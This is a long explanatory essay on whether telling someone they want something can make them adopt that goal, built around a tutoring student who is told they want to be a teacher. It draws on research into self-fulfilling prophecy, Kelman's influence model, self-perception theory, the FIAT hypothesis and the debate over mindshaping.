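# Whether attributing a goal to a person can lead that person to adopt it and keep it

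## What it means to give someone a goal by attributing it

To attribute a goal to someone is to say, imply or act as if that person wants something, whether or not they do. Parents, teachers, doctors and employers do it, as do designers of software that predicts what its users would like to see next. Usually the speaker means only to describe, but a person who hears that they want something may come to want it. The question of whether an attribution can give someone a goal draws on three fields. Sociologists have studied self-fulfilling beliefs since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people take over goals and attitudes from others, and philosophers have argued about what goals and intentions are.

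Suppose a fifteen-year-old tutors younger pupils after school. A trusted adult watches for a while and says, "You want to be a teacher," though the student has never said so. Years later the student is a teacher, and the adult feels vindicated.

### Four explanations of one career

The adult may have been right about the student's goal. A student who already wanted to teach would be likely to take up tutoring, and an attentive observer can notice a goal before the person has put it into words. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, treats accuracy as a rival explanation whenever someone turns out as another person expected. Jussim's *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* concludes that expectations about other people match the facts mainly because the facts were already true when the expectations formed.

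Or the student may have complied without ever much wanting the job. They liked the adult, did not want to seem ungrateful, and applied for teacher training because the adult was sure to ask about it.

The remark may also have changed the student's circumstances without changing what they want. The adult, now convinced that the student wants to teach, writes a reference, finds them a summer job in a school and lets them run a class, all of which make teaching the easy option. Jussim distinguishes two ways a teacher's expectation can become self-fulfilling, through the opportunities a pupil gets and through the pupil's motivation, and only the second resembles a change of goal.

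Finally, the student may have adopted the goal because of the remark. They thought it over, began to imagine themselves teaching a class, and came to want what the adult had said they wanted.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks whether the outcome would change if the belief were different and everything else stayed the same. Suppose an adult tells a student "you want to be a teacher", and the student becomes one. If the student would have become a teacher even if the adult had said "you want to be a nurse", or had said nothing, the remark looks like a report of a goal the student already had. If not, the remark helped lead the student to become a teacher.

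No one can observe the same person both with and without the remark, so an experimenter would need many student tutors and would choose at random which of them hear it. If the groups are large enough, about the same share of each will have wanted to teach from the start, and any surplus of teachers among those who heard the remark is due to it. But compliance, opportunity and adoption would each produce a surplus. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to vary the adult's help separately from the adult's words, and then see what the tutors do once the adult has gone.

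| Explanation | The adult never makes the remark | The adult makes it but gives no help | The adult later leaves the student's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal was already there | Student teaches anyway | Student teaches anyway | Student carries on |
| Compliance | Student is less likely to teach | Student works towards teaching while the adult can see | Effort fades |
| Changed opportunities | Student is less likely to teach | The remark has no effect | Student may stay in the career without having wanted it |
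| Adoption | Student is less likely to teach | Student works towards teaching | Student carries on |

Even a well-controlled experiment can undercount the people who got a goal from having it attributed to them. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) calls a prophecy transformative if the outcome would not have happened without it. It calls a prophecy operative if it brings about an outcome that something else would otherwise have caused, much as a careless bonfire can start a forest fire shortly before lightning would have. A student who takes up teaching because of the remark, but would have made the same decision after a good year at university, adds nothing to the surplus even though the goal came from the remark.

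Another reason to expect small effects, according to Biggs, is that people are hard to fool on purpose. In one caffeine experiment, researchers gave the control group a placebo and told them so, but a third of the group still believed they had taken caffeine. An operation for angina, later found to be physically useless, relieved more pain when enthusiastic surgeons performed it in earnest than when researchers staged it as a sham. Biggs therefore treats the effects of belief measured in experiments as a lower bound. Likewise, a stranger with a researcher's script may have less influence on a student than an adult the student has known for years.

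### Goals, preferences, intentions and values

Someone who tells a student "You want to be a teacher" could be attributing any of several states of mind to them. Noba's *Motives and Goals* defines a goal as the cognitive representation of a desired state. By that definition, the student has the goal if they have an idea of themselves as a teacher and would like it to come true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks one thing above another, as when this student would rather teach than nurse. Preferences are often incomplete, and the entry distinguishes gaps that can be resolved in only one way, once the person reflects or learns more, from gaps that could be resolved in several ways. In the tutoring case, the first explanation assumes that reflection would have led the student only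 to teaching. If the student could as easily have settled on nursing, there was no definite preference for the adult to see, and the remark may have decided which one the student formed.

An intention adds commitment to a desire. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports it, an intention controls conduct, and people tend to stick to it without reconsidering and to work out how to carry it out. Someone can long to teach without this commitment. Psychologists make a similar distinction. *The Goal Concept* (Gollwitzer, 2018) describes the Rubicon model, in which a person first weighs wishes by how desirable and feasible they are, and crosses the Rubicon when one becomes a binding goal. The person then plans, acts and finally evaluates the outcome. The adult's remark could apply to a student who only wishes to teach or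 to one who has committed to it.

"Value" is the loosest of these words. *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt, 2022), lists life goals, cravings, principles and senses of importance among the things people call values. For the tutoring case, it is more useful to define a value narrowly, as a lasting standard by which a person judges goals, such as the conviction that helping children learn is worth one's time. The student could hold that conviction for life and still give up the goal of teaching.

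Gollwitzer distinguishes wanting to be a certain kind of person from believing that one already is. "You want to be a teacher" ascribes what Gollwitzer calls an identity goal, while "you're a born teacher" is a social label, which describes what kind of person the student is. The two should lead to different behaviour after a bad lesson. According to Gollwitzer, theories of the self-concept predict that a person who falls short will revise their view of themselves. A person with an identity goal instead looks for another sign of progress towards it, such as a new qualification, and keeps going.

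### Attribution, assignment and compliance

"You want to be a teacher" attributes a goal to a student by making a true or false claim about their present state of mind. "Apply for teacher training by Friday" assigns a goal. The student can obey or refuse, but there is no claim about their state of mind to correct. "You should think about teaching" recommends a goal. "You'll end up a teacher" is a prediction, which could come true even if the student never wanted the job. In conversation, the same wording can serve different purposes. A driving instructor who says "you want to turn left here" is giving an order, and a student might hear "you want to be a teacher" from a trusted adult the same way. An adult can also attribute a goal without stating it, by handing the student a lesson plan or introducing them to the staff as a future colleague.

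Whatever the adult meant, the student may adopt the goal or only comply with it. Adopting a goal means coming to hold it, so that it guides action even when nobody is watching or rewarding it. Complying means acting in line with a goal because of pressure, reward or politeness, without holding it. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) reviews half a century of work on a model that places a third process, identification, between these two. In this model, people comply to win approval or a reward, or to avoid disapproval or punishment. They identify when they accept influence to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves. They internalise when the new behaviour fits values they already have.

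Kelman published the original experimental test of the model in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful, with control over rewards and penalties; as attractive; as credible; or as none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker only in mind, and one with neither. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change of attitude when that speaker was watching. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed a change when they merely had the speaker in mind, and those who had heard the credible speaker showed one even with neither condition.

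Pressure to agree can even reduce private attitude change. In Kelman's earlier doctoral research, seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then wrote essays about them. Pupils who were strongly encouraged to agree and were sure of a reward for it agreed the most in their essays, but those given a freer choice changed their attitudes more.

The trusted adult in the tutoring case could be all three of Kelman's speakers at once, being able to write a reference, well liked, and knowledgeable about teaching. A student's new enthusiasm may therefore mix the three processes, which look alike from outside while the adult is around. The essay by tsvibt proposes a simpler version of much the same test as Kelman's. Someone who only wants to appear to hold a value has less reason to act on it unobserved, while someone who has adopted it should carry on.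 As tsvibt admits, the test is imperfect because people are never quite sure that nobody will find out, and because they may keep up an appearance in private as practice for doing so in public.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The fourth explanation follows a general pattern that the sociologist Merton (1948) named in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. In his example, the imaginary Last National Bank is sound in 1932, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money to ruin the bank. Astronomers' predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, have no effect on its orbit. Merton wrote of a "reign of error" because the person who made the prophecy can mistakenly cite the outcome as proof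 of having been right all along. The adult who feels vindicated by the student's career may be making this mistake.

Biggs describes a sequence in which one party believes something about another, acts on the belief, and so makes it true. In the tutoring case, the adult believes that the student wants to teach, says so and treats them accordingly, and the student comes to want it. Biggs also relaxes Merton's requirement that the belief start out false. When the earlier state of affairs is hard to determine, the belief need only have been arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality. This looser condition fits a fifteen-year-old with no settled ranking of careers better than it fits a solvent bank.

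The rumour of a bank failure works through the depositors, whatever the bank's president believes, but attributing a goal to someone works only if that person cooperates, and they can refuse. Some students would set out to prove the adult wrong, which would be an instance of Merton's "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because it changes behaviour.

A bank failure is also a public event with a date, while wanting to teach is a state of mind that other people have to infer. An adult who expects a student to have this goal may see it in ordinary behaviour. Jussim calls this bias and distinguishes it from a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the expectation is confirmed only in the observer's mind. The student's later career isn't reliable evidence of the goal either, since some people become teachers because a training place happened to be free, and some who badly want to teach never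 get in.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Velleman takes intentions to be "self-fulfilling expectations" that a person wants to see fulfilled. On this view, a student who comes to expect to teach, and who acts from a wish to fulfill that expectation, intends to teach. Bratman objected that the theory counts too many expectations as intentions, since people also expect to trip over a step or mispronounce a word without intending to. The objection also applies to attribution, because a student can believe an adult's forecast of their career without wanting that career.

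### Five steps, each of which can fail

The claim that an attribution can give a person a lasting goal combines five claims: that the person accepts the attribution, acts on it, makes the goal their own, keeps it, and does not notice where it came from. If each step succeeded four times in five, given the steps before it, only about one person in three would complete all five, so evidence for one step is weak evidence for the combined claim.

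The student can reject the attribution at once, laughing and explaining that they tutor for the money. People can also accept an attribution for poor reasons. Many of the reasons King and Mertens list for treating a prediction as credible have little to do with evidence: the predictor's reputation, wishful thinking, a situation that calls for deference, or simply that some prediction would be useful and this one is available. A fifteen-year-old who has no other answer to the question of what they want to do can easily accept one for that last reason.

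A student whom an adult calls a future teacher may agree and then do nothing. Gollwitzer reports that when people announce an intention tied to an identity they want, and others take notice, they feel closer to having that identity and become less likely to carry out the intention. An adult who tells everyone that the student will teach might have the same effect, although Gollwitzer's finding concerns people's own announcements. The student might also act before accepting the goal, by helping in a classroom out of politeness and believing the adult only afterwards. Self-perception theory would explain this, since it holds that people learn what they want partly by observing what they do.

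Someone who trains as a teacher but still thinks of it as the adult's plan has acted on the goal without making it their own. They are not doing what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls "acting on a desire with which the agent identifies".

Adopting a goal doesn't guarantee keeping it. A student can wholeheartedly adopt the goal of teaching at fifteen and drop it at nineteen after taking a geology course. Stabilisation means that the goal becomes harder to dislodge and persists after the adult stops attributing it to the student. Years in the job are a poor measure of stabilisation, because a salary and a pension can keep people in teaching long after they stop wanting to teach.

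The last step may be missing, because the student may remember the remark word for word and still repeat it at the end of their career. Whether the case then counts as a self-fulfilling prophecy depends on the definition. Biggs's definition requires that people misunderstand the cause. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so Biggs does not count the custom as a self-fulfilling prophecy. King and Mertens do not require the misunderstanding. They give the example of a medical team that withdraws life support from a patient in a coma because of a poor prognosis, knowing that this will cause the patient's death.

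Learning that a goal began with someone else's attribution need not make a person give it up. A student who learns that a chance remark led them into teaching can reasonably continue if they now value the work, whereas a depositor who learns that the bank was sound before the run will wish everyone had left their money in it. The student would have more reason to doubt their memory of having always wanted to teach. But it may be hard to say what would make that memory accurate, and tsvibt leaves open what distinguishes a goal that an observer made up from one that the person already had but held tacitly or pursued badly.

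## How people infer their own goals from what they have done

When an adult tells a student "You want to be a teacher," the student can check the remark against the hours they have already spent tutoring. The social psychologist Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s and 1970s that people learn much of what they know about themselves this way. According to the encyclopedia entry *Self-Perception Theory*, Bem claimed that people infer their attitudes and other inner states from their own behaviour and the circumstances in which they acted. For example, a student who is always reading psychology books may conclude that they are interested in psychology. Bem also claimed that when inner cues are weak, a person has to rely on the same outward evidence as an outside observer.

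How much people can infer from what they have done depends on the circumstances. A student who tutors for good pay learns little from it about whether they like teaching, because the money could explain why they do it. A student who tutors for free has fewer other explanations, so they have more reason to conclude that they like teaching.

### The dispute with cognitive dissonance

Bem offered self-perception as an alternative to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. In Festinger's theory, people feel discomfort when their actions do not fit their beliefs or desires. They cannot undo the action, so they change the belief or desire. According to Cooper's *Cognitive Dissonance* (2019), Festinger had earlier proposed that people have a drive to hold correct opinions, which can lead them to change their attitudes when others disagree, but he came to see that theory as too narrow.

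Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, describes the experiment that both sides tried to explain. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith gave people an extremely tedious task, then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. The people who got $1 came to believe that they had enjoyed the task, while those who got $20 still thought it tedious. On the dissonance account, $1 was too little to justify the lie, so people changed their opinion to relieve the discomfort. Bem thought the result could be explained without discomfort. An observer who hears someone praise a task for $20 will attribute the praise to the money, but will suppose the speaker means it if the payment was only $1. Bem proposed that the participants reasoned about themselves in the same way.

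Both explanations work only if the participants did not know why they had lied. Velleman thinks the main cause was the experimenter's authority, which people tend to underestimate, and doubts that $20 from a stranger would have persuaded most of them. The tutoring student could make a similar mistake. If they help in a classroom because a trusted adult suggested it, and later overlook how hard it was to refuse, they may think the best explanation is that they wanted to teach.

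The two theories make opposite predictions about what happens when an experimenter reminds people of their original attitude. Greenwald (1975) explains that if dissonance theory is right, a reminder should make the dissonance more noticeable and so increase attitude change. If Bem is right, it should reduce the change, because people infer attitudes from behaviour only to the extent that inner cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Snyder and Ebbesen (1972) ran this test and reported a result that favoured self-perception. Velleman doubts that the result settles the question, because dissonance could also discourage the change. Someone just reminded that they found a task tedious can't decide it was fun without noticing that they have changed their mind for no reason.

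A later experiment supported each theory in a different kind of case. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, had people commit to endorsing a position that they either found acceptable or rejected. Some participants could blame any discomfort on an external stimulus. Among these participants, those who had endorsed a position they rejected showed no attitude change relative to people who had little choice about endorsing it, which suggests that discomfort normally drives the change in such cases. Those who had endorsed an acceptable position still changed their attitudes.

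Bem's theory applies to a fifteen-year-old who quite likes children and has no career in mind, because becoming a teacher is a possibility they could accept. A student who hates classrooms has a strong inner cue, so a term of tutoring or an adult's remark should not easily persuade them that they want to teach.

Even in the favourable case, Bem's theory explains only how the student could come to believe that they want to teach. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that people's desires change as well. In a common type of experiment, people choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Afterwards they rate the chosen item more highly and choose it more often in future. If they had revised only their opinion of themselves, their later choices should have stayed the same.

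### The FIAT hypothesis

The essay by tsvibt goes further than Bem and proposes that people acquire many of their goals by reading goals into their past behaviour and then adopting them. FIAT stands for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos", where "telos" is Greek for an end or purpose.

The process starts with inborn tendencies. Newborns look at faces more than at scrambled faces, and people look for food when hungry and pull away from pain, all without needing any idea of what the behaviour is for. People then look back at their behaviour as if a coherent agent had produced it, and work out what that agent would have been trying to do. They adopt the answer as a goal and pursue it more deliberately and effectively than they did when acting from the original tendency alone. This gives them new behaviour to interpret, some of which already reflects goals they adopted earlier, and the process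 repeats.

For example, a child who enjoys being with younger children may start explaining homework to a neighbour. After a few months, the child concludes that they have been trying to help children learn, so they sign up as a tutor and prepare for each session. A year later, the tutoring and preparation look like the early steps of someone who wants to be a teacher.

According to tsvibt, the hypothesis could explain how evolution produced people with coherent goals even though it could not put a concept such as "avoiding death" directly into a newborn's mind. Evolution could make people avoid pain, injury, illness and isolation, and a person who notices what these have in common can come to avoid death as well.

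Cushman had described a similar process, called rationalization, two years earlier. An infant who crawls to a high edge pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the child then works out what belief or desire would have made the action sensible, and adopts it, they learn something true. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid certain seafood because it is taboo, and most of it is toxic. A woman who concludes that the food must be dangerous can work out that she shouldn't give it to sick people either.

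Cushman calls the beliefs and desires that people infer from their own behaviour a "useful fiction". They are fictitious because they did not cause the behaviour, but they tend to be useful because natural selection, reward or cultural selection shaped it, so people can usually learn something from it. This argument applies to goals that people draw from their own instincts, habits and customs. It gives them less reason to trust a goal that comes from an adult's passing remark about their career.

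### Auto-IRL and the missing criterion

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system learns to act in ways that earn it more reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer tries to infer the rewards that would explain a system's behaviour. As one way of describing FIAT, tsvibt suggests that people do "auto-IRL", or IRL on themselves. They construct a reward that would explain their past behaviour, then train themselves on it.

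Goals are hard to infer from behaviour because many different rewards would explain the same actions. Even a reward that is equal for every action is consistent with anything a person has ever done. Someone who tutored for a term might have wanted to teach, earn money, have company or please a parent. The essay leaves open how people choose among such interpretations, and tsvibt acknowledges this by quoting someone else's remark that "interpretation needs a criterion". tsvibt gives the example of infants, who take a special interest in snakes. Some of them might later explain that interest to themselves by deciding that snakes are dangerous, but they could equally decide that snakes are good to eat. Infants are also especially interested in human faces, and they don't usually grow up to fear them.

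Cushman proposes that people weigh possible explanations for their own actions roughly as a Bayesian reasoner would, considering how well each belief or desire would explain the action and how plausible it was beforehand. A belief that snakes shoot crossbows would explain why someone recoiled from a snake, but what they already know about animals rules it out. Prior knowledge is less help to a student who finds it equally plausible that they wanted to teach or that they wanted money.

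Another person's attribution could break the tie. This extends the FIAT hypothesis beyond what tsvibt claims. In the essay, other people matter because a person can adopt the goals that seem to lie behind others' behaviour. A toddler whose mother stops her from touching a glass sculpture learns that her mother values it, and may come to value it herself. The extension instead concerns what others say about the person's own behaviour. One commenter on tsvibt's post made a related point by comparing FIAT to interpellation, a humanities term for the way people come to see themselves as a certain kind of person when others address them as one. *Letting rationalizations out of the box* (2020), one of the replies published with Cushman's *Rationalization is rational*, objects that Cushman's theory similarly neglects many of the interpersonal aspects of rationalization.

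An experiment that Velleman describes comes close to testing the extension. In 1986 Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues had students do a clerical task and then rate how well descriptions fitted what they had just done. Some students saw descriptions such as "aiding the experimenter", and others saw ones such as "earning extra credit". Students who had been thinking of the task mechanically, as making marks on paper, were more likely to accept the description they were shown. They also expressed a stronger preference for future studies that matched it, whether that meant helping or getting ahead. So a stranger's suggestion can give people an interpretation of their actions when they have none of their own. But the students only stated preferences, moments later, and nobody checked whether they had acquired a lasting goal.

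The adult's remark could help the student by providing evidence of what the student already wants. It could also help by settling on one interpretation of what the student wants when nothing about the student favours either, which is closer to what philosophers call mindshaping. A student who mistakes this second kind of remark for evidence can become far too confident in that interpretation.

### Counting the same evidence twice

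Suppose a student is unsure whether they tutor because they want to teach or because they want money, and starts with even odds, 1:1. Tutoring is equally likely either way, so it leaves the odds unchanged. An adult then tells the student, "You want to be a teacher." The student judges that the adult would be three times as likely to say this to someone who wants to teach as to someone who wants money. Using Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising probabilities from evidence, the student multiplies the odds by three to get 3:1, or a 75% probability that they want to teach. A month later, the student volunteers as a classroom assistant. They judge that someone who wants to teach is again three times as likely to do this, so the odds rise to 9:1, or 90%.

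The last step is correct only if the remark did not influence the decision to volunteer. In full, the calculation is:

odds after both = starting odds × P(remark | teach) / P(remark | money) × P(post | teach, remark) / P(post | money, remark)

The final fraction compares how likely the two kinds of student are to take the post once they have heard the remark. Suppose that without the remark, 60% of students who want to teach and 20% of those who want money would take the post, which gives the ratio of 3:1. If the adult's confidence raises the money group to 60% as well, the ratio becomes 1:1 and the probability should stay at 75%. If it raises that group only to 40%, the ratio becomes 1.5:1 and the probability should rise to about 82%.

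The remark may also be weaker evidence than the student thinks. If the adult knew only that the student tutored, and would have said the same to any tutor, the remark adds nothing to what the student already knew.

| Probability that the student wanted to teach all along | Student's own calculation | If the remark led both kinds of student to volunteer equally | If, in addition, the adult would have said it to any tutor |
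|---|---|---|---|
| After tutoring | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After the remark | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| After taking the volunteer post | 90% | 75% | 50% |

The mistake can grow if the student later takes a summer job that the adult found for them. Counting the job as another 3:1 piece of evidence would raise their confidence to 96%, though they have learned nothing new. The adult can make the same mistake by treating the volunteer post as confirmation of the remark that led to it.

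These percentages concern what the student wanted before the adult spoke, not what the student wants now. Bayes' rule only revises beliefs, but according to the FIAT hypothesis, a person who concludes that they have been pursuing a goal tends to adopt it. A student who wrongly arrives at 90% could begin to act as a future teacher would, and then "I want to teach" would be true even though "I always wanted to teach" might not be. The volunteering does not have to be real either, since people in choice blindness experiments defend choices they never made.

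### Rival explanations

tsvibt admits that "hypothesis" may be too grand a word for FIAT, because other explanations often fit the same behaviour. One is signalling, in which people keep up the appearance of a value for others' benefit, and here the reply is the test of whether they go on acting on the value when nobody is watching.

Imitation is harder to exclude. A student who tutors may simply be copying friends who all do the same. According to tsvibt, mere copying should not lead to new behaviour aimed at the same end, whereas a student who has adopted the goal might invent an exercise that none of their friends use. But people may also copy first and adopt the goal later, as an apprentice might after years of following a master's routine. In such cases, the person goes on to interpret behaviour that began as imitation.

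A commenter on the post looked for evidence against FIAT in cases where people pursue a complex goal that they could not have predicted from their own past actions. The commenter considered courtship, since everyone who does it must do it for the first time, but thought that imitation explained it well. Better candidates would be people who do something they have never seen anyone do, and the commenter suggested homosexual intercourse in the 1800s and Christopher Thomas Knight, who went off to live alone in the woods. In reply, tsvibt sketched how courtship could develop from smaller steps: a person feels good near someone, seeks them out, tries to interest them, and then interprets all this as a wish to be with them for a long time. tsvibt called this explanation poor as it stood, because it doesn't show why people don't fall in love with everyone they do a favour for. tsvibt also accepted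 that behaviour could count against FIAT even if imitation explains it fairly well, particularly if people face pressure not to engage in it.

Habit is another possible explanation. People who have put money or effort into a project tend to keep investing in it even when they should stop, and this may only reflect a bias towards sticking with an existing plan. tsvibt replies that both descriptions can be true, just as a soap bubble can be described as both minimising its surface area and obeying local laws of pressure and tension. Evolution may have produced the narrow bias because it had the same benefits as adopting goals from past behaviour. This reply keeps the hypothesis viable, but it also means that a bias towards existing plans no longer counts as evidence for or against it.

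The foot-in-the-door effect looks like better support. People are much more likely to agree to put a large, ugly sign in their front yard if someone has previously asked them to display a small one with a similar message. On a FIAT reading, someone who has taken one step for a cause concludes that the cause matters to them. Velleman describes research from the late 1980s by Eisenberg and colleagues, in which children won prize coupons and the experimenters induced some of them to give part of their winnings to the poor. This first donation made further sharing more likely only among children old enough to understand that personal traits are stable, and the effect was stronger in children who scored higher on a separate measure of the wish to be consistent. We would expect this if the children were drawing conclusions about themselves, although Velleman notes that studies of adults have produced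 conflicting evidence on whether a wish for consistency explains the effect.

Sometimes a first step has the opposite effect, as in moral licensing, where people who have done something good feel free to act against the same purpose afterwards. A student who has tutored all year might decide that they have done enough for children and spend the summer at the beach. tsvibt acknowledges this conflict but doesn't resolve it. A defender of FIAT could say that this student saw the tutoring as an obligation they had met, while another saw it as a sign of what they cared about. But the hypothesis would then fit both outcomes, and it can't predict which one will happen until someone can tell in advance how a person will interpret what they did.

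Another commenter objected that FIAT gives goals too large a role. In the commenter's example, a person moves from "you should not do this to me" to "I should not do this to you", and later states the pattern as a general principle. The principle gains support because it also explains the person's other beliefs, such as that lying and stealing are wrong. The person acquires a value by ordinary reasoning, much as a scientist comes to accept a theory, without asking what goal their past behaviour served. If this is right, adopting goals inferred from one's own behaviour is one case of a more general habit of making sense of things.

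### Doing what one expects to do

Velleman argues that people want to understand what they do and to be able to anticipate it. After acting, they can look for an explanation, as in Bem's theory. Before acting, they can favour actions that they already expect of themselves and would be able to explain. A person's self-image is therefore partly self-fulfilling. Thinking of oneself as interested in jazz can help to make one interested in it, though it may not, but thinking that one is Napoleon cannot make one Napoleon.

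The idea goes back to the psychologist Prescott Lecky, whose book *Self-Consistency* came out in 1945. Lecky considered intelligent students who remained poor spellers despite years of extra teaching. He proposed that they had accepted the suggestion that they were poor spellers and now misspelled words to stay true to that idea of themselves, for the same reason that they refused to steal. Velleman thinks Lecky overstated the case, since many things affect how a person spells, but accepts that the wish for consistency may be one of them.

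Some of the evidence comes from experiments on anger. In 1974 Zillman, Johnson and Day had someone provoke participants, who then exercised hard and got a chance to retaliate. Those who waited longer after the exercise retaliated more intensely. The researchers proposed that people who have just stopped exercising know why their heart is pounding, while people who have rested for a while mistake the remaining arousal for anger and act on it. Few people are proud of being angry, so a wish to think well of oneself does not easily explain the result.

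Evidence that people will act in line with an unflattering self-image is weaker. In 1962 Aronson and Carlsmith gave people an impossible test and made up their scores. Some participants' scores showed repeated failure and then sudden improvement. When these participants could redo the last part, they changed more of their answers than people who had failed throughout, as if they preferred to go on failing. Only some later attempts replicated the finding. Velleman (2000), in *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy*, calls the psychological evidence as a whole indirect, because experimenters obtained it by putting people in abnormal situations.

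In FIAT, people come to have goals, which they then pursue more effectively, whereas in Velleman's view a person can act in line with an expectation without having a goal. Lecky's poor speller, for example, does not aim to spell badly or practise new mistakes, but still acts in line with an expectation of spelling badly. A student who expects to become a teacher could likewise drift into the job because anything else would feel out of character. However, expecting and intending can be close in Velleman's theory, because intentions are themselves self-fulfilling expectations.

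FIAT also differs from the expectation view in that it starts with behaviour that needs interpreting, whereas an expectation can come from anywhere, including another person. An experimenter could compare the two views by telling students, some of whom have tutored and some of whom have not, that they want to be teachers. If people adopt goals only by inferring them from what they have done, the remark should have little effect on those who have never tutored. If expectation is enough, the remark should affect any student who believes it. Students who have never tutored would have less reason to believe it, so the experimenter would also have to measure how strongly each student did.

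## Whether ascribing mental states describes people or shapes them

"You want to be a teacher" sounds like a report of what a student wants, and the adult who says it probably means it that way. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to people, and philosophers disagree about what it is for. The traditional view is that it is for mindreading, or detecting the mental states people already have in order to explain and predict what they do. The rival view is that it is mainly for mindshaping, in which people ascribe mental states to shape one another's behaviour and minds, making everyone easier to predict and work with.

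Peters (2018) notes in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading* that most defenders of mindreading agree that ascriptions sometimes change people, and most defenders of mindshaping agree that people sometimes detect what others think. The two sides disagree about whether mindshaping depends on mindreading or the reverse.

*Mind-making practices* (McGeer, 2015) describes two main versions of the traditional view. In one, people use an informal theory of how minds work, so the adult might reason that teenagers rarely give up their afternoons for something they dislike. In the other, people imagine themselves in someone else's situation and see what they would want. Both versions treat the adult as a kind of scientist, who should drop the hypothesis if the student quits tutoring.

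### Expectations that produce what they describe

Mameli (2001) introduced the word "mindshaping" in *Mindreading, Mindshaping, and Evolution*. In Mameli's account, someone ascribes a mental state to a person, perhaps wrongly, and then expects them to behave accordingly. The expectation affects how others treat the person, and this treatment can produce the state. Mameli therefore describes expectancy effects as a result of mindreading.

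Huebner's review of Zawidzki's book *Mindshaping* describes an example from Mameli. Adults expect young girls to have certain feelings and interests, so they forbid them toys designed for boys and leave them out of "boyish" activities. The girls then have different experiences from boys, which can change how they understand themselves and lead them to act as the adults expected. This can happen without anyone telling a girl what she wants. An adult who notices that she never asks for a toy truck may think the expectation was right.

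The girl could have stopped asking for different reasons, though. She may never have had the chance to find out that she enjoys trucks. If so, giving her one might be enough to change her mind. Or she may have come to think that trucks are not for girls like her, in which case she would refuse one.

Peters describes an invented case that is closer to the tutoring student's. Will, a cabinetmaker, wishfully believes that his sixteen-year-old son Ron wants to be one too. Will gives Ron woodworking tools for his birthdays, shows him how to use them and praises his efforts. Ron enjoys the attention and practises to keep it, and in time he wants to become a cabinetmaker. The example leaves out how practising for attention turns into wanting the career. One possible answer, based on the FIAT hypothesis, is that Ron infers a goal from the hours he has spent in the workshop.

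Mameli proposes that adults' expectations of children have become part of normal human development, including how children learn language and how gender differences arise. If so, children acquire some ordinary abilities and traits because adults expect them to, and an adult who talks a student into a career is using a process that began in infancy.

### Living up to an ascription

In Mameli's account, other people do most of the shaping, while McGeer puts more weight on how people shape themselves. McGeer compares folk psychology to chess, where a beginner learns to make moves that other players will recognise as sensible. A skilled player can then see what an opponent is trying to do, because both follow the same rules and strategies. In the same way, people learn what someone with a given belief or desire is supposed to think and do, and they regulate their own thoughts and actions to match.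 They can understand one another largely because they have all learned to do this.

On this view, when we tell someone what they want, we also tell them how to behave. The Brains Blog illustrates McGeer's position with the example of calling someone nurturing, which makes sense of what they have done and also implies that they ought to keep doing it. Apperly and Fernández Castro (2026) develop the approach in separate talks in the symposium *Mindshaping*, and Fernández Castro makes the same distinction between justifying past behaviour and prescribing future behaviour. Telling the student "You want to be a teacher" would explain why they spend afternoons tutoring and give them a reason to apply for teacher training.

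According to McGeer, a student who is asked "Do you really want to teach?" usually thinks about teaching, including the children and the pay, rather than searching their mind for a desire. They then make up their mind or confirm what they had already decided. They can answer "yes" with authority because they have just formed or reaffirmed the desire. If McGeer is right, an attribution can lead to a goal by raising a question that the student had never considered. But the student might decide against teaching, so the adult's remark could also produce a settled wish to do something else.

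People can regulate their own conduct to fit the mental states they ascribe to themselves. But they can't make another person's behaviour fit an ascription merely by announcing it, as McGeer says in an earlier paper that Peters quotes. An adult who ascribes a goal to a student therefore depends on the student to act on it.

McGeer supports the regulative view by pointing out that people have trouble understanding those who follow different norms. People without autism find autistic people about as hard to understand as autistic people find them. This is puzzling if people without autism just have a working ability to detect mental states, but it makes sense if understanding depends on shared norms. Apperly similarly reports that, in a varied sample of 2,500 adolescents and adults, people found it easier to read the minds of those similar to themselves. However, people who predict others by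 imagining themselves in the other person's position would also do better with similar people, whatever had made them similar.

### Whether shaping came first

In *What Is Mindshaping?*, the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki (2026) makes the stronger claim that humans could become good at mindreading only because they were already shaping one another. He starts from the fact that behaviour depends on whole networks of beliefs and desires. The same sight may frighten one person and leave another indifferent, depending on what each knows about it. Any set of observations is therefore compatible with an unlimited number of thoughts, and nobody has time to sort through them during a conversation. Imitation, teaching, social norms and the stories people tell about themselves reduce the problem by making people more alike. Observers can then ignore most of the possible thoughts, because the people around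 them have learned to find the same facts relevant and the same outcomes desirable.

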